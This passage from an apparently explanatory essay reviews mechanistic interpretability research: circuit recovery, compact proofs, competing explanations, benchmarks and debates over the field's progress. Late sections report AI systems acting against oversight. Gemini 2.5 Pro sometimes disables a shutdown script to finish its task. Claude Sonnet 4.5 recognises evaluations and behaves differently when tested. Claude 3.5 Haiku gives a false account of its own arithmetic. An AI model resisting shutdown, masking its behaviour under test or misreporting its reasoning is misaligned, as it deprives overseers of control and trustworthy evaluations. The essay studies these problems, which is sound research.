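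| Carrying a task | Llama 2 and 3.1 70B | Averaging heads' outputs and adding the sum to new prompts | 84% of few-shot successes on six tasks in Llama 2 70B | Several model families, but not Gemma 3 | The vector also depends on the question's format |

The recovery figures measure different things, so ranking them makes little sense. In these cases, explanations get less detailed as models get larger. Nanda and colleagues could write formulas for most of the neurons in a one-layer network. Function vectors work in a model with 70 billion parameters, but the method doesn't explain anything that happens after the insertion.

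Across the cases, later researchers mostly confirmed where a mechanism was but revised the account of what it did. For example, the 26 name-copying heads still take part when both names appear twice, but the simple algorithm they were thought to carry out doesn't fit that case. FV heads are a partial exception, because Hu and colleagues found a much better set of heads for their addition tasks.

### How complete an explanation is

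In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation to prove how often a model is right over all its possible inputs, which is a stricter standard than faithfulness on a set of test prompts.

In one study, 151 small transformers learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP layer. The head copies the numbers it attends to, and it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given 40, 12, 39 and 7, it puts about 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so 40 gets the highest logit.

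One can prove the accuracy without any of this knowledge by running the model on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof uses the way the head adds things up. Let $f_c(t)$ be the amount by which a number $t$ in the sequence favours the right answer, 40, over a wrong answer $c$, weighted by the attention it attracts before softmax rescales the weights. Leaving aside the effects of position, the model prefers 40 to $c$ when the sum of these terms, $G_c$, is positive. Each number contributes its own term, so

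$$G_c(40, 12, 39, 7) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G_c(40, 12, 12, 7) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,G_c(40, 39, 39, 7)$$

If the model is right about both sequences on the right-hand side, it must also be right about the one on the left, so checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. The proof counts every sequence it can't guarantee as an error, which makes the result a lower bound on accuracy. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

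| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check at most three different numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst of each group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by 25 points. Even that result depends on a step that exploits how little some of the quantities in the model vary. Without that step, the bound drops to 35%.

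Better explanations generally allowed tighter bounds. Some of the short proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of the attended number. This is nearly true, though closer to true in some models than in others, and the bound tended to be tighter in models where it was closer. The relationship was loose: even in the group of proofs where it was clearest, it explained only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network on both accuracy and simplicity.

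Proof is a very demanding standard, though. Mean ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a model with averages, whereas a proof has to assume the worst possible values. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention score separately, the real error was small, but the worst possible combination of the separate errors was orders of magnitude larger, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. If so, a proof could fail even when the explanation of the model is good.

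Gross and colleagues also couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. To show that the head copies what it attends to, they had to multiply out the OV matrices and check the result. Saying that the head copies therefore describes what those weights do, but not how they do it. The same is true of the heads that copy names and repeated text. Of the cases in the table, modular addition seems closest to meeting the standard. The language models all have MLP layers and rescale their vectors, and Gross and colleagues left both to future work.

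### Whether only one explanation fits

Two groups explained the same permutation network differently, and both supported their explanations with ablations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this happens, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Its main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

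When they started from circuits, they found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could implement them. (XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", for instance, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".) They found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm, and all of them passed every intervention test.

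The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so testing them all rules out few circuits. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several functions at once, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a harder task. The counts may also treat a working circuit with a harmless extra connection as a separate circuit. But preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for faithfulness and small size. In one of its examples, swapping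 symmetrical parts of a model turns one minimal explanation into the other, so simplicity gives no reason to choose between them.

In pretrained models, some of the variety is superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how models continue "A B C D ... A B C" with "D", which is what an induction head does. They ran an automatic search that removes unimportant connections one by one, using common tokens in some runs and rare tokens in others. They obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

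The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but a circuit found with one set of tokens generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of tokens found different circuits, so a difference in connections isn't enough to show that the model handles common and rare tokens differently. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models.

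Their result also depended on testing individual connections rather than whole components. When they kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, as many circuit studies do, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.

Other recent results are less reassuring:

- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits that result from different but defensible choices of analysis, and finds that they are not functionally interchangeable.
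- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components stay much the same from one example to the next, but overlap heavily between tasks because they share MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem.

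Méloux and colleagues take seriously the reply that an explanation needn't be unique so long as it lets people predict or control the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same test but fail in the cases that matter. This objection seems right, and it is most important for claims that a model *can't* do something. Finding one circuit for a behaviour shows one way the model can produce it, but disabling that circuit may not stop the behaviour if another circuit can also produce it.

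Another reply is that two descriptions may both be correct. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Sometimes a neural network simply contains two circuits for one behaviour. In the small network that Singh and colleagues trained, the strongest induction head and the other seven heads are separate circuits, and either does the task well. Descriptions at different levels can also be compatible, as when a neuron that reads a wave from the helix also counts as a rule about last digits. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of description fixed, so compatibility between levels doesn't remove the conflict in their networks. It also doesn't settle whether the permutation network multiplies matrices or checks cosets, since those are different computations.

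### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing an explanation and ask only whether two models share one. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, on the assumption that this leaves its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether each model's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. After $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

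$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $s$ is the number of times that a model was closer to its own variant. If the two models are indistinguishable, this happens about half the time, so $s$ is near $n$ and the score is near 1. If it happens every time, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

They first tried the method on transformers that they had programmed with six known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sorted the numbers averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the two that counted them.

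On the name-copying task, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, including *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which found a circuit that was consistent across Pythia sizes but differed from the one in GPT-2. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described may therefore depend more on GPT-2 than on the task.

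Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that uses the same algorithm. Their evidence is promising but limited. Models in the same family share much of their design and training, so their internal vectors could be similar for reasons other than a shared algorithm. The method also needs a good circuit for each model to make the variants, so any mistakes in those circuits carry over to its results.

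### Whether the methods are improving

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to find out whether new interpretability methods improve on older ones. It has two tracks and covers name copying, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

The first track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

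$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well a method finds the parts that help the model, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the method's circuits are from matching the whole model, so zero is best. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at half the sizes and 1.2 at the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as if the circuits matched the model at every size, while CMD is 0.2. The difference matters for name copying because a circuit without the negative heads can score higher than the full model.

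A form of attribution patching had the best average results. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, instead of rerunning the model for each one. Its CMD was 0.03 for name copying in GPT-2 small and 0.00 for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.75 for random circuits in both cases. On the harder science questions, its CMD was 0.22.

Scores near zero are less impressive than they look, because they barely reflect performance on the small circuits that a person might hope to understand. Circuits with under 1% of the connections make up only 1% of the range of $k$, so a method could fail at all of those sizes and its score would worsen by little more than 0.01.

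Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model they trained to contain a known circuit. The best overall method ranked a real connection above a false one 71% of the time, and a closely related method did so 81% of the time. Exact patching of every connection, which had the best CMD for name copying in GPT-2 small, did so only 28% of the time, worse than random ranking. This may be partly because exact patching is slow, so they had to run it on fewer examples. Even so, a method can reproduce a model's behaviour well and still be poor at recovering a known circuit.

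In the second track, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For addition, the variable is whether to carry a one. To test a location on 17 + 25, they replace the activations there with those from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the location is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

The best method here was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the model's internal vectors using the proposed algorithm as a guide. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a vector as a small number of active features, have been one of the field's most popular tools, but they did no better than the vectors' ordinary dimensions. For the position of the right answer to the easier science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, alignment search succeeded 74% of the time on average across layers, ordinary dimensions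 69% and sparse autoencoder features 55%.

Mueller and colleagues infer real progress because MIB clearly separates better methods from worse ones. The poor result for sparse autoencoders makes this more credible, since a benchmark on which every popular method scored well would be of little use. But the progress is mainly in locating mechanisms. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks test where a circuit is, while explaining its parts still mostly takes human work. These explanations are also what later researchers most often revised in the cases above.

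In the test for carrying in Llama 3.1 8B, alignment search succeeded only 54% of the time, or 65% at the best layer. Such a low score could mean that the search method is weak or that the model doesn't carry at all, and the score alone can't show which. Neither GPT-J's errors nor Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 showed any sign of carrying.

Later entries improved some of the results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team combined several circuit-finding methods and raised CPR for name copying in GPT-2 small from the earlier overall winner's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team filtered out connections whose effect changed sign between samples. This matched or slightly improved CMD on several tasks, but CMD was much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, at 0.45 compared with 0.14.

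In the second track, new methods raised the success rate for locating the representation of a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. Results for the carry variable didn't improve, and the one new method tested on it scored 53%. Arad and colleagues warn that some of the more flexible methods may find features that the model doesn't contain, a known problem with powerful probes.

Which method does better still depends on the score used. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two newer methods on twelve combinations of model and task. One had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model, while the other's circuits matched the model much more closely.

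### How recent the tested models are

Three of the benchmark's four public models date from 2024, and the fourth, GPT-2 small, is from 2019. Studies published in 2026 often use models just as old. Bayat Makou and colleagues used Pythia, and Sun and Toneva used Pythia and GPT-2. The newest public models named in the studies of these mechanisms are Gemma 3 and Qwen3, both from 2025. Researchers used these two models to test task vectors and function vectors.

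Kapl and colleagues tested newly trained models for their 2026 paper, but only research models. Such results make it plausible that similar heads exist in commercial models released in 2026, but they are not a direct test. Outside researchers can't run that test when a developer keeps the weights private.

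## Whether these results count as progress in a new science

Results on small or old models can be scientific progress, even if nobody has found a use for them. Dmitry Vaintrob defended roughly this position in the comments on an October 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety.

### What Hilton and Vaintrob disagreed about

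Hilton's post set out ARC's plan to find a mathematical definition of an explanation, which would let a computer find explanations of a network's behaviour and use them automatically. These explanations, which ARC calls heuristic explanations, would be less strict than proofs but more formal than the verbal accounts most interpretability researchers write, which Vaintrob called "story-centric". Vaintrob liked much of ARC's work but saw little evidence that one notion of explanation could support the whole plan. As an extreme comparison, he mentioned Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all physics from cellular automata.

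Hilton replied that explanations in words would fail for AI systems whose concepts people have no words for. He also wrote that mechanistic interpretability had done very little to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. He therefore considered the field largely unproven, and said the same of every approach to AI safety that AI companies weren't already using, including ARC's.

Vaintrob accepted the factual claim but rejected the test. He wrote that by that test Darwin would have earned no credit until his ideas helped to breed better crops. He proposed asking whether researchers understand more about how networks work and have made principled predictions that could turn out false. As evidence, he cited features in superposition, the "rough shape" of some circuits for arithmetic and copying, and rough ideas of higher-level mechanisms such as function vectors. He thought this should count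 as progress in a very new science.

The two positions are compatible. Hilton had called interpretability unproven as a way of making AI safe, and that could be true even if researchers had learned a lot. Vaintrob said his objection applied only if he had understood Hilton correctly, and Hilton replied that they were not far apart. He pointed to ARC's attempts to turn stories about small networks into semi-formal explanations.

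Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected to Vaintrob's evidence about superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. He thought the evidence showed only that neurons don't each do one thing and that the residual stream represents more things than it has dimensions, both of which he would have expected without looking inside a model. Vaintrob largely agreed, but he had been surprised that features were easier to interpret when researchers forced them to be sparse, or active on few inputs. Greenblatt replied that each sparse feature covers only a tiny fraction of what the model does.

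One can ask the same question about the circuits and function vectors, though his objection didn't concern them. Anyone could have guessed that language models copy repeated text, but not which of two mechanisms their induction heads use. The modular addition result was also informative, since similar networks can learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm. Function vectors do a little less well on this test, because the last token had to contain some information about the task for the model to make its prediction there. But it was much harder to guess that 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads would carry enough of that information to start the task on a new prompt.

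### The argument in steps

Vaintrob's argument has roughly this form:

1. A young science makes progress if it explains more and makes predictions that could fail, whether or not anyone can use the results yet.
2. Research on copying, arithmetic and function vectors has done this.
3. Mechanistic interpretability has therefore made progress.

None of these steps is about safety. The case for giving the field money and researchers as a way of making AI safe also depends on the assumption that studying small behaviours will help with large ones.

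The comparison with Darwin shows that a science can progress before it has applications, but not that interpretability is such a science, because a research programme that never led anywhere would also have had no applications in its early years. Vaintrob's other example, Einstein, is more helpful because general relativity earned much of its early credit from a prediction that could have failed. In 1919, astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight and found about twice the deflection that Newton's theory implied, as general relativity had predicted. Vaintrob's argument therefore depends mostly on whether interpretability has made predictions of this kind.

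People in this dispute also apply different standards:

- Understanding requires a correct account of how a model produces a behaviour.
- Usefulness requires doing some job better than simpler methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning.
- Assurance requires good reason to think that a model won't behave dangerously, even in situations that nobody has tested.

Vaintrob was arguing about understanding, Hilton's remark about baselines was about usefulness, and ARC's plan aims at assurance. A result can meet one of these standards without giving much evidence about whether it meets the others.

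Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) offer a fuller criterion for understanding in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A mechanistic explanation should identify parts of the model and show what causal role each plays in producing the behaviour. They doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The induction circuit in a two-layer model meets this criterion well. Function vectors support intervention but leave many of the parts unidentified.

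### Predictions that could have failed

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that interpretability explains things after the fact and rarely predicts them. For example, researchers observed grokking before they explained it. He asked whether there were any counterexamples. Similarly, he argued that behavioural tests can reveal that a model has suddenly learned to copy, and that interpretability added only the finding that induction heads appear at the same time.

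There are counterexamples if one counts predictions about experiments:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| One-layer models should show the early jump in the token-loss difference if each key includes the previous token | They did |
| The number of frequencies used for modular addition should grow with the logarithm of the modulus | It did |
| Making four heads in GPT-2 medium act as they do in the name task should help it name the right colour | Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7% |
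| Inserting "@@" should disrupt line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku | It did in the main example |
| GPT-2 small should fail when both names appear twice | Errors rose from 0.7% to 23%, but the model was usually right |
| Few-shot learning in larger models should depend on induction heads | Removing them did little damage once the FV heads were spared |

The experiment with one-layer models answers part of what Segerie said about induction heads, because the researchers changed the architecture and the jump appeared where it hadn't before. The last two rows also support Vaintrob's view, since an account whose definite prediction turned out to be wrong was at least specific enough to test.

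Segerie is right about a more ambitious kind of prediction, though, since none of the results in the table forecast an ability that a future model would gain. The hidden progress measures for modular addition came closest, but calculating them required knowing what the finished network would do. Most of the successful predictions also came from the people who had proposed the explanations, often about the same models they had studied to find them.

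Another sign of progress is that later researchers have repeatedly used and corrected earlier results. Feucht and colleagues identified a whole class of heads that copy meaning, where Olsson and colleagues had only a few unexplained examples, and Hu and colleagues found Fourier features inside a function vector. When the claim about induction heads and few-shot learning failed, researchers had a better candidate, FV heads, and tested them against induction heads.

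But some disagreements have lasted, such as whether language models add with a clock or a bag of heuristics. Williams and colleagues note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", which seems fair, because researchers share many methods but don't agree on when an explanation is finished. So the evidence supports Vaintrob's claim that the field has made progress, as long as the claim is limited to understanding particular behaviours.

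### From small behaviours to whole models

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against the hope of going further. They compare AI models to the weather, living things and minds, which are complex systems made of huge numbers of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing each molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability researchers should likewise start from large-scale patterns.

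They also argue that a large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If so short an explanation were possible, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, and the risks are often in those cases. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

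This is a good argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but a single behaviour can still have one, as the formula for modular addition shows. But people already knew short rules for addition and copying, so these successes come from the tasks where Hinton's point applies least. Even for addition, Llama 3 8B seems to combine imperfect rules from hundreds of neurons. Function vectors work for tasks without a short rule, such as finding antonyms, but nobody has explained how later layers then find the antonym. The cases studied so far therefore give little evidence about whether researchers can reverse-engineer behaviour that has no short rule.

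Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is reductionist. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms, as a heart contains cells, and an explanation can be mechanistic at any of these levels. The two sides disagree less in practice than their arguments suggest. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. Adding a function vector is very similar, so their objection applies much more to circuits than to function vectors.

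They also call the field's returns over more than a decade "roughly nonexistent". Their examples are images optimised to activate neurons, saliency maps, a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, a circuit study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and sparse autoencoders. This list is a little unfair to the research on circuits, because only the Chinchilla study is about a circuit, and Olah chose the field's name to distance it from saliency maps. Their criticism of the Chinchilla study is fair, though. It took months of intensive work on a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Function vectors and the name-copying circuit have shown similar weaknesses.

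An earlier online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, puts a number on the distance between small successes and large models. One way to score an explanation is to replace part or all of a model with it and calculate

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss on ordinary text and the baseline is something crude, such as predicting words by their frequency. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7, a small model 3 and a large model 2. The small model already makes $4/5$ of the improvement, so an explanation of the large model that scores 80% might cover nothing that the small one couldn't do. One participant estimated that anything below about 98% for GPT-4 would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5, and thought that explanations of large models need to reach about 99%.

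Existing explanations are far below that, even for single heads. The participants estimated that code for strict induction would recover only 10–20% of an induction head's effect on the loss. The copy-suppression explanation of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small scored about 77%, but this fell to 30–40% when researchers also specified how the head chooses where to attend.

Another participant doubted that the threshold had to be so high. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that matters for safety may come from a few crucial places, and an explanation could cover those without covering everything. The same participant was encouraged that models contain any recognisable structure, since they might have been incomprehensible throughout. Both points are reasonable, but the second gives no reason to think that this structure includes the parts that make a model dangerous.

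### Why DeepMind's team turned to measured tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, first author of the modular addition study, announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety and then a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that should show progress towards that goal. Its researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals.

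The team said it changed its approach because rapid progress in AI had brought new opportunities and problems, and because complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off while partial understanding had already proved useful. But it thought the strongest argument for the new approach was that it would probably do more for safety.

The team used its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, to show why researchers need to measure progress on tasks. It had judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal vectors from a few active features. The error fell, but nobody could say how a smaller error was useful. The team learned more when it predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and found that it generally didn't. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things that researchers hadn't thought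 to look for.

The team also described a success. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests. A group led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This is one of the clearest cases in which looking inside a model fixed a practical problem. The group used the same basic operation as the function vector experiments, adding or subtracting a vector, and did not need a circuit.

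In another case, simple methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds suggests that such reasoning isn't always reliable, but here the team could check its interpretation by changing the prompt.

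Most of the results on copying and arithmetic don't meet this standard of usefulness. The team is wary of toy models and GPT-2 small because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models, so it expects more from projects that use them. The *MIB* benchmark provides little evidence of usefulness either, since it compares interpretability methods with one another on tasks chosen for research.

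The team made fairly modest claims for its new approach. It wanted some researchers to continue with basic science, which it admitted might produce the largest breakthroughs, and it did not call ambitious reverse-engineering useless. It also accepted proxy tasks that test understanding, such as testing a prediction made from a hypothesis, which is close to Vaintrob's criterion. The difference is that the team wanted researchers to explain things that matter for safety and to check early, often within two weeks, whether an idea is working.

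David Bau replied at a workshop the same month with *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). His laboratory produced the original function vector study, which he counts as research into basic questions about what thinking is. He compared the pragmatic turn to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when Murano's craftsmen made spectacles that let people go on reading and working. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into telescope lenses, showed Venice's senators distant ships and had his salary doubled. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical value to see, and found the moons of Jupiter.

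Bau thinks the most important aim of interpretability is to help people learn from AI, and he did not argue against useful work. His story about Galileo has the same weakness as the comparison with Darwin, because he chose a curious person who turned out to be right. A reader objected that Galileo hadn't looked at the sky out of idle curiosity, and Bau revised the text to explain that Galileo already found Copernicus's theory compelling. The revision improves the argument, because it shows that Galileo was working on an open question and that what he saw could count for or against an answer. The experiments that separated FV heads from induction heads were driven by curiosity in this sense, but a catalogue of circuits that answered no question would not be.

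### Behaviour that nobody has seen

Assurance is much harder to get than understanding or usefulness. Segerie pointed out that researchers almost always begin by writing a set of prompts that produce the behaviour they want to explain. This was true of the name-copying circuit, and he saw no way such a circuit would help detect deception. A model might also deceive people only in situations it has never encountered, so there may be no plan inside it to find. He also didn't think listing all of a model's features would help. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects, and the most worrying abilities come from many features acting together.

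ARC's plan is meant for this problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by ARC, gives one ARC researcher's view of how the work has changed since Hilton's post. ARC wants to use a model's weights to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to turn up in tests. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, testing 10,000 random prompts gives only about a 1% chance of seeing any failure.

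The account's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Almost every faithfulness score for a language model breaks this rule, because it averages over sample prompts. Some results on small networks do better. Elhage and colleagues read the induction circuit from the weights, and the compact proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy over every possible input. But those proofs cover only tiny models, and redundant circuits make assurance harder in language models.

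ARC's methods haven't met this standard either. Hilton reported that a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models, but did not beat methods that search for inputs that cause those outputs. ARC later described its main success as an algorithm that estimates an MLP's average output on random inputs. On average over networks with random weights, the algorithm is more efficient than running the network on samples. Trained networks are harder because the estimate has to account for the structure that training gives their weights.

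Vaintrob has become less critical of ARC, though his defence of interpretability is unchanged. In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, he writes that he worked there for about three months and left unconvinced that logical and statistical reasoning belonged in one theory. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind, and he now thinks ARC has identified an interesting class of questions that combine the two. He still expects the most ambitious versions of ARC's approach to fail, because some facts about programs are unprovable and others can be hidden with cryptography.

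ARC's account describes a plan to deal with hidden structure by watching training and recording structure as it forms. Analysing only the finished model might be hopeless if someone had deliberately scrambled its weights. The author admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag".
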